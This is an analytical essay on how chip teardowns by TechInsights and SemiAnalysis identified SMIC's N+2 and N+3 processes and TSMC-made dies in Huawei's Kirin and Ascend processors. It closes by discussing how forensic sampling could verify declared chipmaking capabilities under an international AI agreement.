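In 2024 Huawei released the Pura 70 phones with a newly named processor, the Kirin 9010. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9010 Powers the Huawei Pura 70 Ultra* describes the processor's package markings as new but "remarkably similar" to those of earlier Kirins from both TSMC and SMIC. TechInsights analysed the chip itself and concluded with high confidence that SMIC had again used its N+2 process.

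The repair company iFixit opened a Pura 70 Pro and reported in *Huawei’s Kirin 9010 Is a Reality Check for China’s Semiconductor Ambitions* that the phone's Kirin 9010 has the same model number as the 9000S, with a revision code that differs only in the last digit (GFCV121 instead of GFCV120). An industry expert told iFixit that a new chip usually gets its own model number. The markings therefore suggested that the 9010 was a revised 9000S, which was consistent with TechInsights' finding.

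Later in 2024, some people expected the Mate 70 series to have a 5 nm processor. TechInsights instead found the Kirin 9020, an N+2 chip that it called "not a dramatic redesign but rather an incremental improvement" on the 9010, according to the website of 106.5 The Buzz.

Speculation about 5 nm returned in May 2025, when Huawei launched the MateBook Fold laptop without saying which process was used to make its Kirin X90 chip. PhoneArena's *China's SMIC may have used older lithography gear* suggested that SMIC might have reached 5 nm without EUV machines. The Standard's *Huawei's new laptop uses older China made chip* reported widespread industry speculation that the laptop's chip would be made on N+3, SMIC's next process. On 23 June, TechInsights' *Huawei Matebook Contains Kirin X90, using SMIC 7nm (N+2) Technology* (2025) announced that SMIC had made the X90 on its 7 nm N+2 process.

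TechInsights wrote that the finding "likely means" that SMIC did not yet have a 5 nm-class process it could run at scale, and that American controls were probably still holding the company back. Less than six months later, on 11 December, TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified N+3 in Huawei's Mate 80 Pro Max. Because chips take months to get from the factory into a phone, SMIC was probably making N+3 wafers by early autumn and perhaps earlier. TechInsights may still have been right about SMIC's position in June, but the X90 was weak evidence, because Huawei would have chosen the laptop chip's process long before the launch and had good reason to prefer one that SMIC already knew how to run.

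A teardown can prove that a foundry is able to make a particular chip, but it can't rule out that the foundry is able to make more advanced ones. The Kirin 9000S proved that SMIC could make N+2 chips by the summer of 2023. The X90 proved only that SMIC could still make them in 2025, and did not show how close SMIC was to making N+3 chips.

A new product is not evidence of a new process. The Kirin 9000S, 9010, 9020 and X90 all used N+2 over almost two years. Huawei could improve its processors by redesigning the cores or rearranging the layout, and SMIC could raise its yield, without changing the node.

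### TSMC dies in the Ascend 910B

With the AI processors, the error was about who made the chips. Huawei's Ascend 910 was in production in 2019, before the United States tightened its sanctions. TechInsights describes a 456-square-millimetre compute die, which TSMC made on its N7+ process. The successor, the 910B, appeared in servers as early as 2022, although Huawei never formally launched it. The software company iFlytek presented a server with the chip in August 2023, and the internet company Baidu ordered more than 1,000 of the chips that year.

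Most observers assumed that SMIC made the 910B, because TSMC could no longer work for Huawei. Photographs of the 910 and 910B dies seemed to fit this assumption. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's homegrown AI chip examined* showed that the 910B had fewer cores than the 910 and differed from it in many other ways, and its headline attributed the newer die to SMIC. But Huawei designs the cores whichever foundry makes the chip, so a photograph showing a new floorplan does not establish that the manufacturer changed.

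Heise online's *Surprise* reports that TechInsights bought an Atlas 300T A2, a Huawei accelerator card, and ground down its processor. TechInsights found that TSMC had made the die. TweakTown's *Huawei Ascend 910B AI chip has secret TSMC chip inside* dates the release of the findings to 9 October 2024. Bloomberg's *Huawei Technologies’ Latest AI Chips Were Produced by TSMC* (2024) described the still unpublished report on 22 October, more than two years after the 910B first appeared in servers.

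Both companies issued denials. TSMC said it had not supplied Huawei since mid-September 2020. Huawei said it had not produced chips through TSMC since the 2020 rules took effect, and added that it had "never launched the 910B chip". Heise online considered three explanations:

- Huawei was using dies that it had bought by 2020 and stored.
- TSMC was still making dies for Huawei, either directly or through another company.
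- SMIC had copied TSMC's technology more exactly than anybody expected.

The last possibility was the least likely, since TechInsights had been able to tell SMIC's work from TSMC's on the Kirin 9000S. The Kirin 9006C made old stock seem plausible. Heise online also doubted that a front company could have ordered the chip from TSMC without TSMC recognising it, unless Huawei had extensively redesigned the 910B.

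TSMC's customer orders pointed to the second explanation. According to TweakTown, TSMC stopped supplying Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer, and Reuters' sources said Sophgo had ordered chips matching the one in the 910B. Bloomberg later reported that Sophgo had not disclosed that it would resell the dies to Huawei. The chip had also been redesigned, as heise online had thought necessary. The later 910C uses 910B compute dies, which Epoch AI, a research group, puts at about 665 square millimetres, 46 percent larger than the original 910's.

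The laboratory had identified TSMC as the foundry, but the die could not have shown that Sophgo had placed the order. TSMC apparently thought it was supplying Sophgo, so its denial may have been true as far as it knew. Without the teardown, TSMC might have kept supplying Sophgo for some time. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest AI processors were allegedly made by TSMC* cites a Reuters report that TSMC notified the American government only after TechInsights had published its finding.

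By then Huawei had a very large stock of TSMC-made dies. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race* reported in March 2025, citing government officials, that TSMC had made more than 2 million 910B dies for shell companies acting for Huawei. A month later, SemiAnalysis' *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* put the number at 2.9 million. The United States sanctioned Sophgo, and in January 2025 the Commerce Department introduced the Foundry Rule, which lets foundries make advanced chips only for customers on an approved list. According to IFP's *The H20 Problem*, the government was considering a $1 billion fine for TSMC.

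Bloomberg reasonably inferred from the discovery that China still struggled to make enough advanced chips reliably, but this does not mean that SMIC could not make the die. SemiAnalysis says that SMIC's yields were poor, especially for dies this large, so phone processors made better business sense and SMIC used a fairly small part of its capacity for Ascend chips. Huawei would have wanted TSMC's dies even if SMIC could have made some of them, since every die from Taiwan left more of SMIC's capacity for phones.

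### The Ascend 910C

In March 2025, Tom's Hardware's *Huawei reportedly acquired two million Ascend 910 AI chips from TSMC* disputed the finding, arguing that TechInsights had found the original Ascend 910 die. The article said that SMIC made the true 910B on N+1 and its successor, the 910C, on N+2, both without TSMC's involvement, and that the 910C contained only one compute die. SemiAnalysis disagreed in April, reporting that the US government, TechInsights and others had obtained 910Bs and 910Cs, and that all of them contained TSMC dies.

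TechInsights (2025) announced on 25 August that it had completed its first analyses of the 910C and released them to some of its subscribers. The public learned the result more than five weeks later, on 3 October, when Bloomberg's *Huawei Used TSMC, Samsung, SK Hynix Components in Top AI Chips* (2025) reported that TechInsights had found TSMC dies in multiple samples. China blacklisted TechInsights within days.

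TSMC did not dispute the identification. It said the 910C appeared to contain the die that TechInsights had analysed in October 2024, and that it had since stopped making and shipping that die. Because Huawei builds a 910C by packaging two 910B dies together, the March theory was wrong about the samples TechInsights examined. The size of the dies also rules out the original 910.

TechInsights also found high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, from South Korea. HBM consists of stacked memory chips next to the compute dies, and an AI processor needs it to get data quickly enough. One sample contained memory from Samsung and another from SK Hynix, both of an older type called HBM2E. SK Hynix said it had ended all transactions with Huawei after the 2020 restrictions, and Samsung said it followed American export rules.

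Neither statement explains how Huawei got the memory, but the company may not have had to smuggle it. The United States did not restrict HBM sales to China as a whole until December 2024, and according to CSIS the plan had leaked in August. SemiAnalysis estimates that Samsung supplied 11.4 million HBM stacks to China, 7 million of them in the month between the rule's announcement and its enforcement. It puts China's total at 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million 910Cs.

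The teardowns did not show that every 910C had TSMC dies. TechInsights had at least two samples, because the memory suppliers differed, but Bloomberg did not say how many. If half of all 910Cs had SMIC dies, two random samples would both have TSMC dies a quarter of the time, and ten would all have them about once in a thousand times. But the samples were unlikely to be random, because processors from one seller may well come from the same batch. SemiAnalysis itself says Huawei's shipments included dies from both foundries.

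The age of a 910C is harder to determine than that of the laptop processor. TSMC's chips for the Kirin 9006C were already packaged in 2020. The 910C's dies came from what SemiAnalysis calls a "die bank", a stock that Huawei could package when needed. A date code on the package would give the assembly date even if the dies were a year older. TSMC's statement implies that the dies in the 910C were at least ten months old when TechInsights announced its analysis.

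### Why counting AI chips overstates domestic production

These stocks would have misled anyone who measured Chinese chipmaking by counting finished AI processors. SemiAnalysis estimated in September 2025 that Huawei had shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, most of them 910Bs, and would ship 805,000 in 2025, including 653,000 910Cs. A 910B needs one of these dies and a 910C needs two. If all the other processors were 910Bs, the finished products contained

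507,000 + 152,000 + 2 × 653,000 = 1,965,000 dies.

Huawei also lost some dies during packaging. Industry sources told CSIS that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived the process. If the same was true of the 910B, Huawei needed about 2.6 million dies (1,965,000 / 0.75). According to SemiAnalysis, it got 2.9 million from TSMC. Huawei could therefore have built all 1.3 million processors without any dies from SMIC.

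Huawei did use dies made by SMIC, and SemiAnalysis expected some of Huawei's supply of TSMC dies to last into 2026. But the number of finished processors alone could not show how many of the dies, if any, were made in China.

Suppose China had declared, under an agreement, that its factories had made enough dies for 200,000 Ascends in 2025, the upper limit Kessler gave Congress. Inspectors who found 805,000 new processors might have accused China of hiding three quarters of its production, although the other 605,000 could have come from the TSMC stock. If China had instead wanted to appear self-sufficient and declared all 805,000 as domestic, the same count would have seemed to confirm it. To test either declaration, the inspectors would have needed to open a sample of processors and estimate how many contained Chinese dies. They would also have needed evidence of when the factories made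 those dies, because SMIC can store its own dies as easily as Huawei stored TSMC's.

The stockpile may also explain part of the disagreement over Kessler's figure, which SemiAnalysis called "significantly off the mark". Kessler may have counted only processors that China could make without foreign dies, while the 805,000 figure included processors with foreign dies. That would not settle the whole disagreement, because SemiAnalysis thought SMIC could make more than a million Ascend dies as soon as early 2026 using only a small part of its capacity.

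A count of finished processors can also understate how many dies SMIC makes. SemiAnalysis thought that a shortage of HBM would limit Huawei in 2025 and leave some dies waiting for memory. It expected SMIC to make enough dies that year for 1 million 910Cs and almost half a million 910Bs, but it expected Huawei to ship only 805,000 processors. The same article estimated that Huawei could have built only 1,175,000 Ascends with plentiful memory, which is difficult to reconcile with the die forecast. Under either estimate, SMIC could have been making dies that would not appear in finished products.

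In Epoch AI's model, Huawei uses up the last of its foreign stock in 2026. That year's new processor, the Ascend 950, relies much more heavily on SMIC. It has two compute dies of about 400 square millimetres each, while the 910C has two of about 665, and Huawei probably made them smaller to improve the yield. At a defect density that would leave half of all Kirin 9000S chips free of random defects, about 1 percent of the larger dies would be free of them, compared with 7 percent of the smaller ones. At the lower density that Patel and colleagues reported in 2023, the shares would be 39 percent for the larger dies and 57 percent for the smaller ones.

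As the stock runs out, the number of finished Ascends should become a better guide to what SMIC makes. Other Huawei products could still be a poor guide. SemiAnalysis believes that Huawei kept getting networking chips and a server processor from TSMC through shell companies, and that TSMC made some of them on its 5 nm process. If so, some of the foreign chips in Huawei's products were newly made.

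## New processes, a blacklisted laboratory and stacked chips, from October 2025

On 9 October 2025, China's Ministry of Commerce put TechInsights on its unreliable entity list, six days after Bloomberg reported what the laboratory had found in the Ascend 910C. According to Xinhua's *China adds 14 foreign entities to unreliable entity list* (2025), the order bars TechInsights and 13 other organisations from trading with China or making new investments there. It also forbids anyone in China to do business or cooperate with them, especially by giving them data or sensitive information. Global Trade Alert's *China*, an entry in a database of trade measures, includes nine TechInsights subsidiaries on the list and shows no revocation date for the order.

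The ministry (MOFCOM) accused several organisations together of "so-called military-technical cooperation" with Taiwan, "egregious statements concerning China", and helping foreign governments to suppress Chinese companies. It did not say which charge applied to whom. iTiger's *China Announces Implementation of Sanctions* (2025) reprints the list, which consists mostly of defence companies such as BAE Systems and Elbit Systems of America. The Taiwan charge probably concerned them, and the charge of helping foreign governments fits TechInsights best. The 910C report appears to have prompted the order, but MOFCOM did not mention it, and an order against 14 organisations may well have taken more than six days to prepare.

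The order does little to stop TechInsights from getting phones. It binds people in China, and Huawei sells so many phones that someone with no connection to TechInsights can easily take one abroad and resell it. AI processors are harder to get, because Huawei sells them mostly to Chinese companies, and a company that passed one on to TechInsights would now be breaking Chinese law. A laboratory that buys through intermediaries also knows less about whether its samples come from different batches. The ban on giving data matters most for information that TechInsights can't get by examining a chip, such as when a factory began production or how many wafers it processes. Outsiders have mostly learned this kind of information from people in the industry.

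### N+3 in the Kirin 9030

TechInsights still got hold of Huawei's next flagship phone. On 11 December, sixteen days after Huawei launched the Mate 80 series, the firm announced that SMIC had made the Kirin 9030 on N+3. It did not explain in the announcement how it had obtained the phone. It had needed only six days for the Mate 60 Pro, but earlier in 2025, before the listing, it had needed more than three weeks for the Kirin X90, so there is no sign that the order slowed the work.

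Observers had guessed for months that the new processor would use a 5 nm process, a 6 nm process or an improved N+2. TechInsights called N+3 "a scaled evolution" of SMIC's 7-nanometre-class technology, denser than N+2 but "significantly less scaled" than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung. A week later, TechInsights' *Huawei Mate 80 Pro Max Teardown Confirms Kirin 9030 Pro* (2025) described N+3's performance as "approaching 5nm-class technology". The statements are compatible because the first is about dimensions and the second about performance, but a reader who saw only the second could easily have concluded that SMIC had nearly reached 5 nm. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei's latest mobile is armed with China's most advanced process node* reported the more careful version, that N+3 lagged behind 5 nm.

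The firm kept publishing about the chip well into 2026. TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (SMIC N+3) Huawei Mate 80 Process Analysis* (March 2026) covers its structure and materials. TechInsights' later *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro Process Flow Analysis* reconstructs the complete set of lithography masks and the patterning method for each layer. These reports examine how SMIC made N+3, which takes much longer to work out than identifying the process used for the chip. As with N+2, the measurements are available only to subscribers.

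### A second laboratory measures N+3

On 14 June 2026, SemiAnalysis published the first public report from its own teardown laboratory, which included the dimensions of N+3. Until then, outsiders had depended almost entirely on TechInsights to identify SMIC's processes. The two firms are rivals. In the report, Ahmad and Wagner write that TechInsights has enjoyed "virtually no credible competition for decades", and they advertise their own services several times. If TechInsights had misidentified the process, SemiAnalysis would have had a commercial reason to say so.

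They compared the Kirin 9030 with the Helio G99, a cheap phone processor from the Taiwanese designer MediaTek that TSMC makes on N6. The Helio is only about a fifth of the Kirin's size, but the point was to compare the manufacturing, and both processes descend from earlier 7 nm ones. Their cross-sections gave these dimensions for N+3:

| Dimension | N+3 | Change from N+2 | Patterning inferred |
|---|---|---|---|
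| Gate pitch | 57 nm | −9.5% | – |
| Cell height | 228 nm | −9.5% | – |
| Metal 0 pitch | 32.5 nm | −19% | Quadruple |
| Metal 1 pitch | 38 nm | −9.5% | Double |
| Metal 2 pitch | 40 nm | −5% | Double |
| Metal 3 pitch | 44 nm | None | – |

The evidence for quadruple patterning begins with the metal 0 pitch of 32.5 nm. SMIC's metal 1 and metal 2 are at the limit of double patterning with DUV, about 38 to 40 nm, and metal 0 is beyond it. With quadruple patterning, SMIC could have started from ridges at a pitch of 130 nm (4 × 32.5), which is easy to print with DUV.

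The pitch alone does not rule out EUV, which Lin estimates can print a pitch of about 32 nm in a single exposure. The line widths are better evidence. They alternate between about 21.5 and 24 nm, as one would expect if SMIC had made the lines with spacers and some of the spacers or ridges were slightly off. There is no obvious reason why a single exposure would produce a regular alternation. Ahmad and Wagner say only that the layer is "consistent with" quadruple patterning.

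The cross-sections also show a drawback of the tight pitch, as the trenches that hold the metal 0 wires narrow towards the bottom much more than those of metal 1 and metal 2. Some narrowing is deliberate because it helps copper fill the trench without leaving holes, but Ahmad and Wagner attribute its extent to how narrow and deep SMIC had to make the trenches.

They think that SMIC used quadruple patterning for the fins as well, starting from ridges 128 nm apart to produce a 32 nm grid. This reconstruction is less certain, because every gap between fins on an even grid should be a multiple of 32 nm, but the wider gaps they report in the processor cores alternate between 78 and 88 nm. They also considered ridges at two different pitches, but rejected that explanation as unusually complicated after looking at the fins in a block of memory. Either way, they measured a fin pitch of 30 to 32 nm,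 which is too small for double patterning with DUV.

Smaller pitches account for only part of N+3's density. N+3 has the same gate pitch as N6, but its cells are 12 nm shorter, partly because SMIC uses a technique called contact over active gate. Chipmakers normally connect a wire to each gate beside the working part of the transistor, which takes up room in the cell. On N+3, SMIC puts the contact directly on top of the working part, where a small misalignment can cause a short circuit. TSMC did not do this on N6. N+3 has 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, about 5 percent more than N6.

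The areas of whole circuits provide a check on these measurements. Gate pitch multiplied by cell height fell by 18 percent between N+2 and N+3. A 128-kibibyte block of cache memory also shrank by 18 percent. The middle-sized processor cores, whose design hardly changed between the Kirin 9020 and the 9030, shrank by about 22 percent, and better layout could account for the extra few percent. Ahmad and Wagner had not taken a Kirin 9020 apart, so they relied on photographs of it by Kurnal Insights, a small firm that specialises in die images. A serious error in the N+3 pitches would probably have shown up as a mismatch with the photographs.

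Memory cells shrank by about 19 percent, but N+2's cells had been unusually large, so SMIC was partly catching up. Ahmad and Wagner directly measured only one type of N+3 memory cell, a fast one with eight transistors. They used it to estimate that the densest ordinary cell has an area of 0.026 µm², about the same as on Samsung's first 7 nm process. They also warn that the smallest dimensions come from a handful of cuts.

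Ahmad and Wagner describe a hypothetical successor comparable to TSMC's N5, with a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 198 nm, still made without EUV. SMIC would need quadruple patterning for metal 2 as well, and they expect the move to this process to be harder than the move from N+2 to N+3. The estimate gives laboratories an idea of the dimensions to look for, but it is not evidence that SMIC is developing such a process.

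### Why a tighter wire pitch than Intel's does not mean a better process

SemiAnalysis's headline compares the metal 0 pitch on N+3 with that on Panther Lake, a processor Intel makes on 18A, its most advanced process. The pitch is 32.5 nm on N+3, about 10 percent tighter than the 36 nm on Panther Lake. Ahmad and Wagner immediately call this a cherry-picked metric.

Metal 0 connects transistors only within a cell. Signals that leave the cell travel through metal 2 and the layers above it. On N+3, metal 0 also carries power through rails 55 nm wide along the top and bottom of every cell, with five signal wires between them, compared with four on N+2 and N6. Intel supplies power to 18A chips from the back of the wafer, which leaves the front wiring free for signals and lets Intel space the wires farther apart. SMIC needed tightly spaced metal 0 wires partly because it had not moved power delivery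 to the back of the wafer.

Density gives a fairer comparison. Ahmad and Wagner put N+3's density 38 percent below that of 18A's dense cells. Even 18A's faster, larger cells fit about 164 million transistors into a square millimetre, compared with 113 million for N+3.

The finished chips differ even more. Huawei's fastest core draws 4.5 watts, while one of Apple's low-power cores does 20 percent more integer work on about 1 watt. The difference partly reflects Apple's better core designs, so it is an unreliable measure of the gap between SMIC and TSMC. Ahmad and Wagner also find that the Kirin 9030's smaller cores could not hold their rated top speeds, possibly because of heat, power or stability.

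### How far the measurements agree

TechInsights and SemiAnalysis agree on everything both have made public. Both identify the process as N+3, place it in the 7-nanometre class, and find it denser than N+2 and clearly less dense than commercial 5 nm processes. By SemiAnalysis's figures, N+3 is about 18 percent less dense than N5. Only a TechInsights subscriber could check whether the two laboratories also agree on the pitches to within a nanometre or two.

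Huawei provided a check of its own three weeks before the SemiAnalysis report. Tingbo He (2026), in *A Time Scaling Theory for Multi-Layer Electronic Systems*, gave a starting density of 155 million transistors per square millimetre for the company's phone processors. The author runs Huawei's chip business, and TrendForce identifies the starting point as the Kirin 9030 Pro. The paper also states the formula:

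D = 2 / (gate pitch × cell height)

The 2 is there because each gate that crosses a cell forms two transistors, one of each polarity. With Ahmad and Wagner's dimensions, the result is

D = 2 / (57 nm × 228 nm) ≈ 154 million per square millimetre,

which is within 1 percent of Huawei's figure. The dimensions of N+2 would give 126 million. Huawei had never published the pitches, but its density figure agrees closely with what a foreign laboratory measured.

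The agreement confirms only the product of the two dimensions, since a gate pitch of 54 nm and a cell height of 239 nm would also give 155 million. Ahmad and Wagner discuss Huawei's plans at length, so they could have seen the paper before they published. But to fake the match, they would have had to adjust measurements that any laboratory could repeat on a phone bought in a shop.

Huawei's formula gives much higher numbers than the metric Ahmad and Wagner use, because it assumes unbroken rows of transistors with no space lost between cells. Anyone who compared Huawei's 155 million with the 138 million usually given for TSMC's 5 nm process, N5, would wrongly conclude that SMIC had overtaken it. By Huawei's formula, even TSMC's N6 reaches 146 million.

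TechInsights' *HiSilicon Kirin 9030 Pro (Huawei Mate 80 Series) Advanced Packaging* (2026) describes the processor as "fully manufactured in China". The memory stacked on top of it is a separate component, and its supplier varies between phones. In the Mate 80 Pro Max phones that SemiAnalysis bought, some of the memory came from Samsung and some from the Chinese company CXMT, so a laboratory that opened only one phone would have found only one of the two suppliers.

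### The Kirin 9050 Pro and its two dies

Huawei presented its next processor, the Kirin 9050 Pro, on 7 September 2026 with the Mate XT 2, a phone that folds in three. The phone went on sale five days later. TechNode (2026) called the processor the first new Kirin in six years that Huawei had introduced at a flagship phone launch. The company advertised a density of 238 million transistors per square millimetre, up from 155 million, and said it had not needed a new process node.

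Huawei did this by stacking two dies. In an ordinary processor, a signal crossing the chip has to travel the whole distance sideways. Huawei's LogicFolding design spreads a circuit over two dies joined by copper contacts 1.5 micrometres apart, so a signal can go up or down instead of across. Tingbo He reports that this shortened the wires in one representative core by about 30 percent. Shorter wires delay signals less, and the top speed of the main cores rose from 2.75 to 3.1 GHz. Huawei folded only selected parts of the design, along the paths that limit its speed.

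The first photographs of the dies appeared on 30 September, eighteen days after the phone went on sale. IT之家's *华为首款“韬定律逻辑折叠”芯片海思麒麟9050 Pro裸片显微照首曝* (2026) reports that Kurnal Insights found two dies, each 11.13 by 10.84 mm. One contains mainly logic and the other mainly cache memory. By 3 October, the video channel Geekerwan had published a teardown in which a laboratory sliced the chip open. Bùi, in *Teardown shows Huawei Kirin 9050 Pro uses a 3D V-Cache-like stacked design*, describes about 80,000 vertical connections through the lower die that carry power and signals to both dies. These connections make about 8 percent of the lower die's usable area unavailable for circuits.

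How much logic Huawei had folded was less clear. Downing (2026), in *Qualcomm will license patents behind Huawei's LogicFolding chip architecture, report says*, raised the question because the lower die is mostly cache and input-output circuits. AMD already sells processors with extra cache on a second die. According to Bùi, though, the main blocks of the Kirin span both dies. In the fastest core, most of the execution units are on the upper die, and the caches are directly below them. The design seems closer to AMD's than Huawei's general description of LogicFolding suggests, but it fits the company's statement that this first version was conservative.

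Both accounts attribute the logic die to N+3 and the cache die to N+2. IT之家 takes this from the X user Taog_1575, who had studied the die photographs, and Bùi notes that neither Huawei nor SMIC has confirmed it. Photographs of whole dies don't show individual gates, but the size of the cache blocks can help identify the node. The 128-kibibyte blocks that Ahmad and Wagner compared measure 0.0477 square millimetres on N+2 and 0.0392 on N+3. Each is about 0.2 mm across, large enough to measure in a good photograph. The method fails if Huawei redesigned the blocks, which is possible, since it claims to have made the memory more than 40 percent faster. The attribution is plausible because Tingbo He writes that LogicFolding can join wafers from different nodes. However, it is much less certain than the identification of N+3 in the Kirin 9030, for which two laboratories had measured the process.

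Bùi also describes N+2 as roughly equal to TSMC's N6 and N+3 as slightly better than N6. By Ahmad and Wagner's measurements, however, N+3 matches N6, and N+2 is closer to TSMC's older N7.

Stacking also complicates estimates of yield. IT之家 points out that each die is smaller than the Kirin 9030 Pro's and should therefore yield better, but that Huawei uses the chip only in the most expensive Mate 90 models, perhaps because few complete stacks work. If the factory bonds whole wafers, as Tingbo He's description implies, it can't choose which dies to pair, and a stack works only if both dies are good. The formula for random defects must then use the combined area of both dies, 241 square millimetres, compared with about 140 for the Kirin 9030. At 0.65 defects per square centimetre, the density at which half of all Kirin 9000S chips would work, the share without defects falls from 40 percent for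 the Kirin 9030 to 21 percent for the stack. At 0.14, it falls from 82 to 71 percent. Spare circuits would raise all of these yields.

Each processor also takes up space on two wafers, so anyone estimating SMIC's output from Huawei's phone sales now has to count two dies for every Kirin 9050 Pro, possibly made on two different processes.

### Density per package

Huawei's figure of 238 million transistors per square millimetre counts the transistors in both dies but the area of only one. Dividing by the area of both gives 119 million, less than the 155 million of the Kirin 9030 Pro. A lower density is what one would expect if SMIC made half of the chip on an older process. The published formula has no term for a second layer, and Tingbo He does not explain how Huawei adapted it.

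An outsider who mistook 238 million for the density of a single layer would think SMIC had advanced by several generations in a year, even if its lithography had not changed. Scaled to the metric that Ahmad and Wagner use, the figure is about 174 million (113.4 × 238 / 155), which is between the faster and the denser cells of Intel's 18A. Ahmad and Wagner had warned of this mistake before the phone came out. When they applied Huawei's way of counting to AMD's MI450X, an AI processor that also stacks one die on another, they got 460 million, nearly twice what Huawei announced for the Kirin.

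The number of transistors per unit area gives at least a rough idea of the node for a single-layer chip, but not for a stacked one, because a designer can raise the figure by adding another layer from any process, old or new. Huawei expects to use three, four or more layers over the next decade. A laboratory can still determine the node from gate pitch, cell height and metal pitch, but it has to measure each die separately.

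### Another factory for SMIC's processes

Hua Hong, China's second-largest chipmaker, seems about to join SMIC in making 7 nm chips. Reuters' *China chipmaker readies 7 nm production as Beijing ramps up self-sufficiency drive* (March 2026) cites four people familiar with the matter, who said that Hua Hong's foundry business, Huali Microelectronics, was preparing a 7 nm process at a Shanghai plant that had previously made 22 and 28 nm chips. Two of them said Huali planned an initial capacity of a few thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026. Biren, a Chinese designer of AI processors that lost access to TSMC in 2023, was already preparing a test chip.

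Reuters could not find out how Hua Hong acquired the process. Three of its sources said that Huawei had worked with the company, and another said that SiCarrier, a Huawei-backed equipment maker, had supported the development. heise's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* called it plausible that Hua Hong was adopting SMIC's process. The licence for N+2 and N+3 that Ahmad and Wagner reported in June would explain Hua Hong's progress, but they give it one sentence and name no source, so the licence is much less certain than the existence of Hua Hong's 7 nm project.

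TrendForce, citing Reuters, reports that the US Commerce Department wrote to the American equipment makers Lam Research, Applied Materials and KLA to restrict supplies to two Hua Hong plants that officials believed might be involved in producing China's most advanced chips. *Hua Hong Grace completes Huali Micoelectronics acquisition, state parent raises stake* (Chen, 2026) reports that another Hua Hong company completed its purchase of 97.5 percent of Huali in September.

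If Ahmad and Wagner are right about the licence, a chip's dimensions will no longer show which of the two companies made it. This hardly affects the Kirin 9050 Pro, because Huali planned to have its first capacity, a few thousand wafers a month, only by the end of 2026, too late to supply a phone that went on sale in September. It will be harder to establish who made an N+2 chip that goes on sale in 2027, especially if it is a Biren chip.

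## How forensic analysis could test a declared process

When TechInsights measured N+2 and N+3, SMIC had made no claims about either process's dimensions that the measurements could disprove. If China declared what its factories can make under an agreement, a laboratory could compare a chip with the declaration, and a mismatch would be evidence of a breach as well as information about SMIC.

### What a testable declaration would contain

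A node name alone would not be enough to identify a declared process. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025), written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, contains a draft treaty that would stop countries from building AI much smarter than humans. It defines advanced chips as those made with processes "at least as advanced as the 28 nanometer process node". The imprecision of node names may do little harm at 28 nm, because the processes that matter most for AI are several generations finer. But a limit at "7 nm" would be disputed immediately, because TechInsights described N+3 both as an extension of 7 nm technology and as "approaching 5nm-class".

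The declaration therefore needs to include dimensions. The example below uses the dimensions that Ahmad and Wagner measured or estimated for N+3, but the building, date and number of wafers are invented.

| Entry | Example | What a chip sample can test |
|---|---|---|
| Factory | One named building in Shanghai | Only whether the chip matches reference samples from that building |
| Process name | N+3 | Only whether the chip has the dimensions declared under that name |
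| Gate pitch and cell height | 57 nm and 228 nm | Both, directly |
| Metal pitches | 32.5 nm (metal 0) and 40 nm (metal 2) | Both, directly |
| Area of the densest memory cell | 0.026 µm² | Yes, if the chip contains that cell |
| Start of risk production | June 2025 | Can refute a date that is too late, but can't confirm one |
| Wafers per month | 10,000 | Almost nothing |

If a phone goes on sale in November with a chip from a process declared to have entered risk production the following month, the declared date is false. A chip that goes on sale after the declared date doesn't confirm it, because companies can store dies for years, as Huawei did with dies made by TSMC.

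A state could also declare a limit, promising that no factory in the country makes chips with features smaller than certain dimensions. The limit would have to cover several dimensions. In the successor to N+3 that Ahmad and Wagner imagine, the gate pitch shrinks only from 57 to 54 nm, while the cell height falls from 228 to 198 nm. If the limit covered gate pitch alone, the laboratory would have to detect a difference of 3 nm. A limit on transistors per square millimetre would be worse, since a designer can exceed it by stacking two dies made with an older process.

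The parties would also have to agree on definitions. Published fin pitches for TSMC's first 7 nm process range from 30 to 33 nm, a 10 percent difference before any measurement error. The declaration should name the layer and cell type for each dimension. It should also specify whether the ceiling covers experimental wafers, because a research line can make a few chips on a new process long before a factory sells any.

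### Choosing the samples

The laboratory could buy chips on the open market, as TechInsights and SemiAnalysis do. This needs no cooperation from the state, and nobody in the factory knows which phones the laboratory will buy. But the laboratory can only test products on sale, and it has to work out where each chip came from. Inspectors with access to a factory could pick wafers themselves, including unfinished ones and ones that will never leave the building. If the state chose the samples, it could choose compliant ones, so chips it hands over are useful mainly as references.

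For random samples, the chance of finding at least one chip from an undeclared process is

P = 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

where f is that process's share of all the chips and n is the number sampled. For a 95 percent chance, the laboratory needs 29 chips if the share is 10 percent, 299 if it is 1 percent, and about 3,000 if it is 0.1 percent.

Baker (2023), in *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties*, made a similar calculation for a treaty on AI training. Inspectors would have to examine 58,000 chips a year to have a 90 percent chance of catching a violation that involved 100,000 chips out of 2.5 billion, or 580,000 a year if it involved only 10,000. They could conceivably examine that many if they only had to find each chip in a data centre and check its identifier, but not if they had to cut each one up and photograph it under an electron microscope.

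Testing a process should take far fewer cross-sections, because dies that a factory makes with the same masks have nearly the same dimensions. The laboratory could open many products, sort the dies by size and floorplan, and cut only one or two of each kind. It would still have to open products from several sellers, since SemiAnalysis believes Huawei sold the Ascend 910C with dies from two foundries under one name.

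### Custody and reference samples

A laboratory must be able to show that the chip it measured is the one that was collected. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) faces the same problem when it inspects civil nuclear sites, where its inspectors wipe surfaces with cotton swipes to pick up traces of uranium and plutonium. According to the IAEA's *Swipe Check*, the swipe kits come sealed from a clean room, and inspectors open them only where they take the sample. The swipes then travel in sealed bags to the laboratory at Seibersdorf, Austria. Before sending samples on to other laboratories, the agency removes the names of the country and site, and it mixes in control samples of known composition.

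Inspectors sampling chips would need to guard against substitution, though contamination would hardly matter. An inspector who takes a wafer from a production line could photograph it, record its number and seal it in a container. A die contains millions of repeated cells, so the inspector could have it cut into pieces, give one to each laboratory and keep another in case of a dispute. The IAEA likewise archives its samples at Seibersdorf.

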